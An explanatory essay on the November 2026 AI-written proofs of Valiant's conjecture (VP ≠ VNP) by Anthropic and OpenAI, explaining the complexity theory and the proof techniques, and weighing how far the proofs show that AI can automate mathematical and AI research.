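# The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP as evidence about the automation of research

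## Valiant's conjecture and the argument from its proof to automated research

On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem of theoretical computer science since Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979. AI models wrote both proofs, and a computer program checked every step.

Valiant's conjecture is that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, differ. It belongs to complexity theory, which studies the minimum work a computation needs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, described the finding as of interest mostly to complexity theorists for now, which seems right about the theorem itself. How the proofs came about matters to more people. Specialists had worked on the problem for 47 years without getting close, and then two companies published AI-written solutions within four hours of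 each other. Anyone forecasting how soon AI will do scientific research on its own, or the research that produces better AI, has to decide how much weight to give that.

### Circuits, determinants and permanents

An arithmetic circuit is a recipe for building a polynomial from variables and constants. Each step adds or multiplies two expressions that are already available, and the circuit's size is the number of steps. A circuit may reuse intermediate results, which can save many steps. Multiplying out x¹⁶ one factor at a time takes fifteen multiplications, while squaring repeatedly (x², x⁴, x⁸, x¹⁶) takes four. The basic question about any polynomial is the size of its smallest circuit.

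Valiant's conjecture concerns two polynomials that look almost the same, the permanent and the determinant. Both are computed from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. The permanent is the sum of all the products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The determinant is the sum of the same products, but with a minus sign on half of them. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has two such products, ad and bc, so its permanent is ad + bc and its determinant is ad − bc. For the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 and the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2.

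An n × n matrix has n! such products, too many to add one by one once n exceeds about twenty. The determinant can be computed faster. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change it, so we can use row operations to make every entry below the diagonal zero and then multiply the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second leaves the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is 1 × (−2) = −2. This works because the minus signs make the extra products created by a row operation cancel in pairs. In the permanent those products add up instead, so the same operation changes the permanent from 10 to −2.

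This shortcut, Gaussian elimination, uses division, which arithmetic circuits lack. But in 1984 Stuart Berkowitz found a method that uses only addition and multiplication, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The determinant therefore has circuits of polynomial size, meaning their size stays below some fixed power of n.

Nobody has found a comparable method for the permanent. The standard one, which Herbert Ryser published in 1963, multiplies the row sums and then corrects for the products that use a column twice. For the 2 × 2 matrix that gives (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, or 3×7 − 3 − 8 = 10. For an n × n matrix the corrections run over all 2ⁿ subsets of the columns. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) compares the number of operations for the determinant and the permanent, leaving out constant factors. At n = 10,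 the determinant takes about n⁴, or 10,000, operations, and Ryser's formula, which takes about n² × 2ⁿ, needs some 100,000. At n = 30, the determinant needs only 810,000, while Ryser's formula needs 970 billion. That is still far fewer than adding up the products one at a time would take, because at n = 30 the number of products has 33 digits.

### VP, VNP and the conjecture

Any single polynomial has a circuit of some fixed size, so the theory concerns families with one polynomial for each n, such as the determinants of n × n matrices. VP, which includes the determinant family, is the class of families whose number of variables, degree and smallest circuit size all grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

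VNP is the class of polynomial families obtained by summing a VP polynomial over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables. In symbols, f(x) = Σ g(x, e), where g is in VP and e runs over all strings of m zeros and ones. A small arithmetic circuit can compute each term, but the sum has 2ᵐ terms.

The permanent fits this form. Each entry of the matrix has a switch, which is 1 if the entry is picked and 0 if it is not. Each term is the product of the row sums, where a row sum adds up the picked entries in that row, multiplied by a factor (1 − ee′) for every pair of switches e and e′ that share a row or a column. If two picked entries share a row or a column, one of those factors is 0 and the term vanishes. If a row has no picked entry, its sum is 0 and the term also vanishes. The remaining terms are those that pick exactly one entry from each row and each column. A 2 × 2 matrix has four switches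 and so sixteen settings. Two of these contribute ad and bc, and the other fourteen contribute 0.

Valiant proved that the permanent is also the hardest member of VNP, or "complete" for it. One can obtain any family in VNP from the permanents of moderately larger matrices just by filling in their entries with variables and constants. Valiant treated a matrix as a network in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Each product in the permanent corresponds to a way of covering all the points with closed loops, and he designed small pieces of network whose loops imitate the switches in an arbitrary VNP sum. So polynomial-size circuits for the permanent would give polynomial-size circuits for everything in VNP, and VP would equal VNP.

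The one exception is number systems of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same. The permanent then equals the determinant, as Peter Bürgisser's survey *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) notes, and is easy to compute. Mathematicians have to use a different polynomial to separate the classes there.

Valiant's conjecture is that VP and VNP differ. Outside characteristic 2, this is equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size circuits.

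The conjecture also bears on a question that doesn't involve computation. Changing the sign of b in the 2 × 2 matrix gives a matrix whose determinant is ad + bc, the permanent of the original. In 1913 George Pólya asked when sign changes can turn the permanent into a determinant in this way. They cannot for general matrices of size 3 × 3 or larger. The permanent can still be written as the determinant of a bigger matrix whose entries are variables and constants, and Valiant asked how much bigger that matrix has to be. If VP and VNP differ, no matrix of polynomial size is big enough.

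### Lower bounds before 2026

One can show that a polynomial has a small circuit by writing the circuit down. A lower bound is a proof that every circuit computing the polynomial has at least a certain size, so it has to rule out even circuits that nobody has thought of. Proving Valiant's conjecture requires a superpolynomial lower bound, which grows faster than every fixed power of n. Counting arguments show that many polynomials need circuits this large, but not that the permanent is one of them.

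The best general technique dates from 1973 and gives only small lower bounds. Volker Strassen considered circuits that compute the powers x₁ᵈ, x₂ᵈ, …, xₙᵈ all at once. Setting each power equal to 1 gives a system of equations with dⁿ solutions in the complex numbers. By Bézout's theorem, each multiplication can at most double the number of solutions, so the circuit needs at least log₂(dⁿ) = n log₂ d multiplications. Ten years later Walter Baur and Strassen extended the bound to a single polynomial, the sum of those powers. They showed how to turn a circuit for any polynomial into one that computes all its partial derivatives and is larger by at most a constant factor.

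With n variables and degree about n, that comes to n log n. A circuit that uses all n variables has size at least close to n, so the bound is barely above the trivial one. The m × m permanent has m² variables. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the two proofs, nobody in over forty years had improved on a bound of order m² log m. For a 30 × 30 matrix, that is about 4,400 operations, ignoring constant factors, while the best known circuit uses some 970 billion.

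Researchers who could not prove lower bounds for all circuits tried restricted ones. A common restriction is constant depth, which caps the number of layers of additions and multiplications however large the input grows. Strong lower bounds for constant-depth Boolean circuits, which work on true/false values, date from the 1980s, but progress on arithmetic circuits lagged far behind. *Some Closure Results for Polynomial Factorization and Applications* (2018) reported that the best known lower bound for constant-depth arithmetic circuits was less than quadratic. Even for circuits of depth three, the shallowest interesting case, the best lower bound was just short of cubic, as *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022) recounts.

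In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial lower bound for circuits of every constant depth. Their hard polynomial comes from multiplying d matrices of size n × n, with d at most a small multiple of log n. *AC^0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard* (2025) states that the circuit size is at least n raised to the power d^ε, where ε depends only on the depth. Michael Forbes extended the result to all number systems in 2024, and it follows that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent.

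This was the furthest the human effort got, and it did not cover general circuits. The number ε shrinks exponentially as the depth grows, so the bound quickly becomes too weak to be useful for deeper circuits. A general circuit in VP can have many layers, and the standard method of flattening it only reduces the depth to about (log n)². Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had also developed Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that applied algebraic geometry and representation theory to the permanent and the determinant, but it had not produced the separation either. By early October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had made some progress on the permanent-versus-determinant question. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a cubic lower bound, which is still far short of the conjecture because the conjecture requires a bound that grows faster than any fixed power.

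The record supports calling the problem hard, with two qualifications. First, almost everyone expected the conjecture to be true, so a prover, human or AI, knew which answer to try to prove. *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) observes that if the conjecture were false, most of the complexity classes that researchers study would collapse into one another. Second, specialists thought of the problem as the easier relative of a harder one. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the field had considered it a "warmup" since the late 1970s. Even so, it stayed open for 47 years. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, according to a *New Scientist* report relayed by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

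### The relation to P versus NP

P versus NP is a related but harder problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Factoring a large number into primes is in NP because a computer can quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it.

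The P versus NP question has been connected with automated mathematics from the start. In 1956, fifteen years before Stephen Cook stated the problem in its modern form, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that could find a proof of length n in roughly n or n² steps. Gödel reasoned that such a machine could completely replace mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a machine that does this for every statement. It would not stop an AI system from finding particular proofs that mathematicians want, which is all that happened in November.

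VP and VNP are the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The stronger, "nonuniform" form of P ≠ NP, which allows a separate circuit for every input length, implies VP ≠ VNP, although for number systems such as the complex numbers the known proof also assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. This is why Bürgisser writes in his survey that the algebraic statement has to be proved first. VP ≠ VNP is not known to imply P ≠ NP, so the new theorem leaves P versus NP open.

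Part of the reason is that arithmetic circuits are a weak kind of computer. They have to build the polynomial itself, correct for any numbers one plugs in, while an ordinary program can look at the individual bits of its input and exploit any pattern it finds. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity gives an example of the difference. One can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero by plugging in random numbers, which is fast and almost always right. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP) even for circuits with only two layers. The Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is a statement about counting solutions that is weaker than P ≠ NP, and the new theorem does not imply even that.

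The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not prove that P ≠ NP, and they have raised confidence in it only slightly. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 95% before the proofs and 96% after them.

### Lean

Both companies released their proofs in two versions, a paper for human readers and a translation into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, an author writes down a theorem (the formal statement) and then a proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the ones before by fixed rules of logic. The translation is laborious because, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, a proof for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, while Lean needs every step and can start only from the small part of mathematics already translated. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠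 VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, by 新智元's count. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

### The argument from the proofs to automated research

People are quick to infer from AI's proof of Valiant's conjecture that AI will soon do research, but the full argument has seven premises.

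1. The problem was hard. Able people wanted a proof and could not find one, so the proof was not simply waiting for the first person with enough patience.
2. AI found the proof. Anthropic credits an internal research model, one that the company uses itself and has not released, and says that its staff helped with the presentation. The argument needs the mathematical ideas to have come from the model.
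3. The proof is right, and it is a proof of Valiant's conjecture and not of some similar-looking statement.
4. It goes beyond earlier AI results. If AI models were already producing mathematics of this depth, one more theorem adds little.
5. It came sooner than experts expected. A forecaster who saw it coming has no reason to change the forecast now.
6. Such ability carries over to other sciences. This is a claim about transfer, the extent to which ability in one kind of research predicts ability in another.
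7. It carries over to AI research, so that AI systems can do the work of developing better AI systems: choosing ideas, running experiments and judging the results.

The argument needs each of these premises for a different reason. If the proof were wrong, or if people had supplied the ideas, nothing would follow about AI's ability to do research. If the proof were right but unsurprising, AI might still be on the verge of automating research, but the proof would give us no new reason to think so. One could also accept everything about the mathematics and still reject the premise that the ability transfers to other fields. In mathematics with Lean, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly and reliably without a human expert, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. Testing a new hypothesis in biology is slower because someone has to grow the cells.

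## What the two papers prove, and how

Valiant's conjecture follows if the size of circuits for the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of n. Both papers prove this with an explicit bound. Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", proves that any arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix has size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). The Ω means that, for large enough n, the exponent is at least some fixed positive multiple of (log n)^(4/3). Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

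Faisal gives Anthropic's theorem in a form that is easier to picture, in which the circuit needs more than n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)) operations for some constant c. The two forms agree because n equals 2^(log n). OpenAI's version has a fourth root instead of a cube root. Each bound is n raised to an exponent that keeps growing, very slowly, as n grows.

### How large the bounds are

If the hidden constants are 1, logarithms are to base 2 and n = 2^k, then a fixed power n^c is 2^(ck) and Anthropic's bound is 2^(k^(4/3)). Anthropic's bound is larger only when k^(4/3) exceeds ck, which means k must exceed c³. For OpenAI's bound, k must exceed c⁴.

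| Fixed power | Anthropic's bound passes it at | OpenAI's bound passes it at |
|---|---|---|
| n² | n = 2⁸ (256) | n = 2¹⁶ (65,536) |
| n³ | n = 2²⁷ (about 134 million) | n = 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) |
| n⁴ | n = 2⁶⁴ | n = 2²⁵⁶ |
| n¹⁰ | n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, the number of rows in the matrix, so both are superpolynomial and either one proves the conjecture. But they are far below exponential. For a matrix with 2²⁷ rows, Anthropic's bound is 2⁸¹, which has 25 digits. The best known circuits have size around 2ⁿ, which has about 40 million digits for the same matrix.

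The theorem describes how the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows with n, but it gives no useful bound for small matrices. At n = 30, with the constant still set to 1, Anthropic's bound is about 320 operations, fewer than the matrix's 900 entries. The old bound, of order n² log n, is better at that size.

Neither bound proves the stronger form of Valiant's conjecture, which says the permanent has no circuits of "quasipolynomial" size, such as n^(log n). With n = 2^k, that size is 2^(k²), and k² is much larger than k^(4/3). Most complexity theorists believe the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, but the two papers establish only the weakest kind of hardness that still separates VP from VNP.

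The jump from earlier results is still large. Valiant asked how big a matrix is needed to write the n × n permanent as a determinant. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives n²/2 as the best lower bound then known on the number of rows, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* later improved this to a cubic bound. The circuit theorem implies a larger bound in one step. An m × m determinant has a circuit of size about m⁴, so if m were small, the permanent would have a small circuit too. Hence m⁴ must be at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). Taking the fourth root changes only the hidden constant, so m is also at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)).

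Progress on weaker kinds of circuit had been just as modest. A formula is a circuit that cannot reuse intermediate results, which makes lower bounds easier to prove. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, from earlier in 2026, proves a bound of order n⁴/log n over number systems such as the rationals. Since every formula is also a circuit, the November theorems also improve on this bound for large n.

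### Why "every field" includes characteristic 2

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rational numbers or the complex numbers. Some fields are finite, and the smallest has only the elements 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Circuits can use any constant from the field they work over, so there is a separate version of Valiant's conjecture for each field.

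Anthropic's paper gives a bound for the permanent that excludes characteristic 2, where the permanent equals the determinant and has small circuits. To cover that case, as its title requires, the paper gives the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which is also in VNP. Faisal reports that this second bound holds over every field.

Valiant pictured a matrix as a network of arrows between points, in which each product in the permanent is a set of closed loops. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial keeps only the products that make a single loop through all the points. For a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), the permanent has six products. The product bfg goes from point 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and cdh goes the other way. The other four each contain at least one arrow from a point to itself, so the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is bfg + cdh.

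The shortcut for the determinant doesn't work for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, even in characteristic 2, because the polynomial lacks most of the determinant's products and row operations can change the total. Valiant showed that this polynomial is complete for VNP over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

### Circuits that only approximate

Both papers also go beyond the original conjecture. Faisal reports that Anthropic's bound holds for approximating circuits as well as exact ones, and 新智元 reports the same of OpenAI's bound, although OpenAI's Lean check covers only exact circuits.

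An approximating circuit contains a small number ε, and its output approaches the desired polynomial as ε shrinks to zero. Approximating a polynomial this way can take a smaller circuit than computing it exactly. For example, building x²y exactly out of cubes of simple sums takes three cubes, but approximating it takes only two. The expression ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) equals x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3, and the last two terms vanish as ε goes to zero. A lower bound that covers approximation has to hold even for circuits that use savings of this kind.

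### Anthropic's strategy

According to Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity, the proof uses a variant of Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum" to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other with a diagonalization. All three tools are older than the proof.

Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the obvious way takes eight multiplications, and he had found a method that takes seven. The method also works on matrices whose entries are matrices, so a 4 × 4 product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications and an 8 × 8 product takes 343. The asymptotic rank is the factor by which the number of multiplications grows, in the long run, each time the matrix size doubles. For Strassen's method it is 7. The OpenAI collection lists a method with an exponent of 9/4, which corresponds to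 a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.76.

To show that such a cost cannot fall below some value, Strassen looked at ways of assigning a number to every task of this kind. He required four things:

- A single multiplication gets the number 1.
- Two separate tasks together get the sum of their numbers.
- Nesting one task inside another multiplies their numbers.
- A task that reduces to another never gets the larger number of the two.

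The asymptotic spectrum is the collection of all such measures. One of them assigns 2 × 2 matrix multiplication the number 4, so the work grows at least fourfold per level. Strassen proved that if no measure assigns task A a larger number than task B, then many nested copies of A reduce to about as many nested copies of B. So for any two tasks, either such a reduction exists or some measure rules it out.

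A rank argument is the standard way to prove lower bounds for restricted circuits. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. One way to apply it to a polynomial is to split the variables into two groups, x and y, and write the coefficients in a table with a row for each product of x variables and a column for each product of y variables. For x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, the table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its rank is 2. For (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), both rows are (1, 1), and the rank is 1. Any product of an x part and a y part has rank at most 1, and a sum of s such products has rank at most s. So a polynomial whose table has rank 1,000 can't be written as a sum of fewer than 1,000 such products. Researchers have used many kinds of table, and Fortnow doesn't say which one Anthropic's proof uses.

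Diagonalization produces an object that is missing from a list by making it differ from every entry. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. For example, given the strings 010, 110 and 001, flipping the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third gives 100, which differs from each string in at least one place. In complexity theory, the list contains all programs or circuits below a certain size. A diagonalization proof defines a function that simulates each of them on some input and gives a different answer, so none of them can compute it.

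The drawback is that simulating a circuit takes at least as many steps as the circuit has gates, so a function that diagonalizes against large circuits is itself very hard to compute. That is fine for proving that some hard function exists. But to prove Valiant's conjecture this way, the polynomial that disagrees with all the small circuits has to be in VNP. Otherwise the permanent cannot express it, and we can't infer anything about the permanent from its hardness.

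Aaronson's account of the two proofs suggests how they get around this. He writes that both use some "highly nontrivial" form of compression or shortening and diagonalize at the end. Arguments of this type usually proceed by contradiction. If the permanent had small circuits, so would everything else in VNP, and one could use this to shorten long computations. If they became short enough, the polynomial that differs from every polynomial with a small circuit would itself have a small circuit, so it would have to differ from itself.

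Fortnow's two cases fit this picture, although neither he nor Aaronson spells out the connection. If one of Strassen's measures is large, a rank argument can turn that directly into a lower bound. If all of them are small, Strassen's theorem gives the efficient reductions that a compression step needs. This reading is a guess, but it would explain why the proof needs both a classical lower-bound technique and one that had hardly been used to prove lower bounds for arithmetic circuits.

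### OpenAI's route

OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long, less than half the length of Anthropic's, and proves a weaker bound. At n = 2⁸¹ in the example above, OpenAI's bound is 2²⁴³ and Anthropic's is about 2³⁵⁰.

Observers disagree about how different the arguments are. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, since both compress first and then diagonalize, but said he understood little of them so far. 新智元 describes two separate routes. 张 says the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Fortnow discusses only Anthropic's proof, so his division into a rank case and a diagonalization case may not apply to OpenAI's. The different exponents at least show that one paper is not a rewording of the other.

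The similarity may come partly from shared sources. Both companies' models learned from much the same published mathematics, and 新智元 reports that the bibliography of Anthropic's paper includes a manuscript from OpenAI. A forecaster should therefore not treat the two efforts as fully independent.

### Barriers to lower bounds

Complexity theorists have proved several theorems, known as barriers, each showing that no argument of a certain type can separate P from NP. Two of these barriers matter for judging the new proofs.

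Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural-proofs barrier in the 1990s. Most proofs of lower bounds for Boolean circuits worked by finding a property that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if most functions have the property and an efficient algorithm can check for it from the function's full table of values. Checking for the property would then distinguish random functions, which usually have it, from functions with small circuits, which never do. But modern cryptography relies on functions with small circuits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If those functions exist, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for general Boolean circuits.

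Rank arguments are natural in this sense because a random polynomial's table of coefficients nearly always has the highest possible rank, and rank is easy to compute. Diagonalization instead builds one particular polynomial to disagree with each small circuit in turn, without relying on any property that most polynomials share. This is why Aaronson thinks diagonalization lets both proofs avoid the barrier. Anthropic's proof also contains a rank argument, but only for one of its two cases, so it presumably doesn't provide a test that works against all small circuits.

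Avoiding this barrier is less impressive here than it would be for P versus NP, because nobody knows whether the barrier exists for arithmetic circuits. The algebraic counterpart of a natural property is an easily computed equation in a polynomial's coefficients that every polynomial with small circuits satisfies and some other polynomials don't. If the permanent needs exponential-size circuits, no such equations exist for VNP. But a natural proof of Valiant's conjecture would need equations only for VP, and mathematicians have shown that these exist for families in VP whose coefficients stay small.

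The relativization barrier is a more awkward fit, because it was meant for diagonalization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs that can consult an "oracle", a device that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. They constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which the two differ. An argument that works whatever oracle the programs have therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP. Ordinary diagonalization is such an argument, because it only runs the programs and reverses their answers, which it can do with or without an oracle.

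An algebraic version of the relativization barrier would presumably give circuits free use of some very hard polynomial. Aaronson suspects that there is an explanation of how the new proofs get past such a barrier, but says he can't give it yet. A commenter on his post asked whether an algebraic version exists at all. The explanation may lie in the compression step, since an argument that shortens circuits may have to use their internal structure and not just their outputs. This matters for P versus NP because, if the proofs avoid relativization by a trick that depends on polynomials, the trick may be useless for ordinary programs.

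### Geometric Complexity Theory

Before November, the best-known plan for proving the conjecture was Geometric Complexity Theory, which Mulmuley and Sohoni set out in 2001. They considered all the polynomials obtained from the determinant of an m × m matrix by replacing its variables with linear combinations of variables, along with the limits of these polynomials. They asked whether this set contains the n × n permanent, multiplied by a power of an extra variable to make the degrees match. If no m polynomial in n is large enough for the set to contain it, then the permanent can't be written as a determinant of polynomial size, even approximately.

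Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to answer the question using symmetry. Swapping two rows of a matrix, for example, reverses the sign of the determinant but leaves the permanent unchanged. Representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices, can be used to break the functions on each set of polynomials into standard building blocks. If some block occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant, the permanent cannot belong to the determinant's set. They planned to find such a block for every n.

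In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this test cannot give a superpolynomial bound, as 新智元 also recounts. Their proof did not rule out a finer test that counts how many times each block occurs.

Neither new proof follows the programme's plan. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Aaronson says both proofs take a more direct route. Both still reach the programme's first goal. If the permanent were a limit of polynomial-size determinants, the circuits for those determinants would be small approximating circuits for the permanent, and the new bounds rule out such circuits. Fortnow says he does not know what this means for the future of the programme, whose longer-term target was P versus NP.

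This history gives a slight reason to doubt that the problem was as hard as its age suggests. For more than two decades, much of the effort went into an approach that turned out to be unnecessary, which may explain some of the 47 years the problem stayed open.

### Whether the ideas are new

The main ingredients are old. Complexity theorists were using diagonalization by 1965, when Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed with it that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book", and Fortnow published a survey of it in 2000. The bibliography of Anthropic's paper lists more than a hundred works, by 新智元's count, and starts with a 1918 paper by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan.

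People had even connected diagonalization with this problem. Santhanam and Tzameret (2024), in *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas*, studied an algebraic proof system in which each proof is an arithmetic circuit. They used diagonalization to construct a sequence of logical formulas that have no polynomial-size proofs in that system exactly when VP and VNP differ. This restated the conjecture as a question about proof size but did not settle it. Still, a human or AI reading the paper could have learned that diagonalization was worth trying.

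The new part seems to be the compression and the way it joins Strassen's theory to diagonalization. Specialists who have commented on the technique rate it highly. Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond earlier methods. According to 张, he also told *New Scientist* that it provides a powerful tool for studying how hard computations are, and that its range of application needs more study. His assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models merely looked up a known argument.

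"Recombination" is therefore a fair description but a weak objection. Most good proofs by people combine known tools, and specialists who badly wanted this result had had these tools for decades. The more serious reservation is that Fortnow and Aaronson both wrote within about a day of the release, too soon for anyone to have absorbed a hundred pages of new mathematics. They may change their minds about which steps were original once somebody has written a simpler version of the proof.

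The experts are more restrained about what the technique can do next. Varun Kanade of Oxford, also in the *New Scientist* report that 张 relays, says P versus NP will need new mathematical methods. Fortnow agrees, because the proof offers no way to handle the full power of ordinary computation, and he considers P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson is less sure and thinks a proof could follow within days or take more than a year.

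## How much of the work the AI did

The proofs support the case for automated research only if the mathematical ideas came from the models. Producing a theorem involves several jobs, and a company could truthfully say its AI "proved" something even if people did two or three of them. The table draws on Faisal for Anthropic and 新智元 for OpenAI.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Unknown | Unknown |
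| Finding the idea | Internal research model | Unnamed internal model |
| Working out the proof | Internal research model | Unnamed internal model |
| Writing the paper | The model, with staff improving the presentation | Human share unknown |
| Formalizing it in Lean | The model | Human share unknown |
| Judging the result | AI readers compared the formal statement with the paper; no human mathematician had checked the proof at release | Unknown |

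Anthropic gives the fuller account. Its paper's byline lists only its model, Claude, and the company. Anthropic had finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a week earlier, and 新智元 reports that Claude worked on that one with the mathematician Levent Alpöge from 6 October to 16 November. Anthropic therefore probably left people off the new paper deliberately, as a claim about who did the mathematics. "Improving the presentation" is vague, though, and could mean correcting typos or reorganizing 70 pages so that a specialist can follow them.

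OpenAI disclosed less. It lists itself as the only author and doesn't say whether the model belongs to its GPT series.

Both companies gain from giving their models as much credit as possible, but outside researchers give a similar account. On the day of the two releases, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. The question had been open for decades, and Aaronson says his wife spent roughly two years on it. Khanna and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified the argument. Academics have good reason to claim ideas as their own, so when they credit a model instead, that is better evidence than a company's statement about its own product.

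The claim that Claude did the formalizing is also easy to believe. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, "largely autonomously", to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean version of the VP ≠ VNP proof is less than one percent as long. But the Fermat project started from a proof that people had already found, so it is little evidence about whether Claude can find ideas.

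### What the companies left out

Neither company said how long its model ran, according to 新智元. The accounts by Faisal, 张, 新智元 and miho (2026, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*) also don't give the computing cost, the prompts, the number of attempts or any earlier failures on the same problem.

The companies have been more open about how they got other results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude in the summer to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", which is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question by raising the proportion of those zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper and wrote a concise version for experts.

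OpenAI gave a cost for ten results it published around the start of August. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, and that people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the figure as a cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. If it had tried a hundred at $2,000 each and solved ten, the cost per solution would have been $20,000.

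The missing prompts matter most for judging who had the ideas. Willison notes that when Anthropic used Claude to look for cryptographic weaknesses, one prompt included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", which encourages ambition without supplying any mathematics. But Santhanam and Tzameret had already connected diagonalization with Valiant's conjecture, so an instruction to combine diagonalization with Strassen's asymptotic spectrum would have given the model a good part of the strategy. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote such a prompt, and Anthropic's statement that the model discovered the result would be misleading if someone had, but forecasters have only that statement to rely on.

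Knowing about earlier failed attempts would help show what kind of ability this is. If Claude had tried Valiant's conjecture in August and made no progress, its success in November would suggest fast improvement. If the November model failed thousands of times before one attempt passed, the success would owe more to the use of Lean to pick out a correct proof. Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with both histories.

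### Why the proofs came out on the same day

Anthropic's files went public at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November and OpenAI's at 09:30, according to 新智元. In San Francisco, that was 1:43 p.m. and 5:30 p.m. on the 23rd.

OpenAI almost certainly had its proof before Anthropic published, because three hours and 47 minutes would have been very little time to find a new proof and write 440,000 lines of Lean. In September, OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution. OpenAI's update log dates the VP ≠ VNP result to 6 November, although 新智元 points out that the company offered no evidence for the date. OpenAI says it will let mathematicians decide who was first.

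The simplest explanation for the short gap is that OpenAI published because Anthropic had. If each company had independently picked a random moment in November, the chance of them publishing this close together would be about one in a hundred. OpenAI also had other work ready, and published nine more mathematical papers the next day, as miho reports. A number of the new results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. If the VP ≠ VNP proof also came from that framework, it was part of a wider campaign and less likely to be a lucky one-off.

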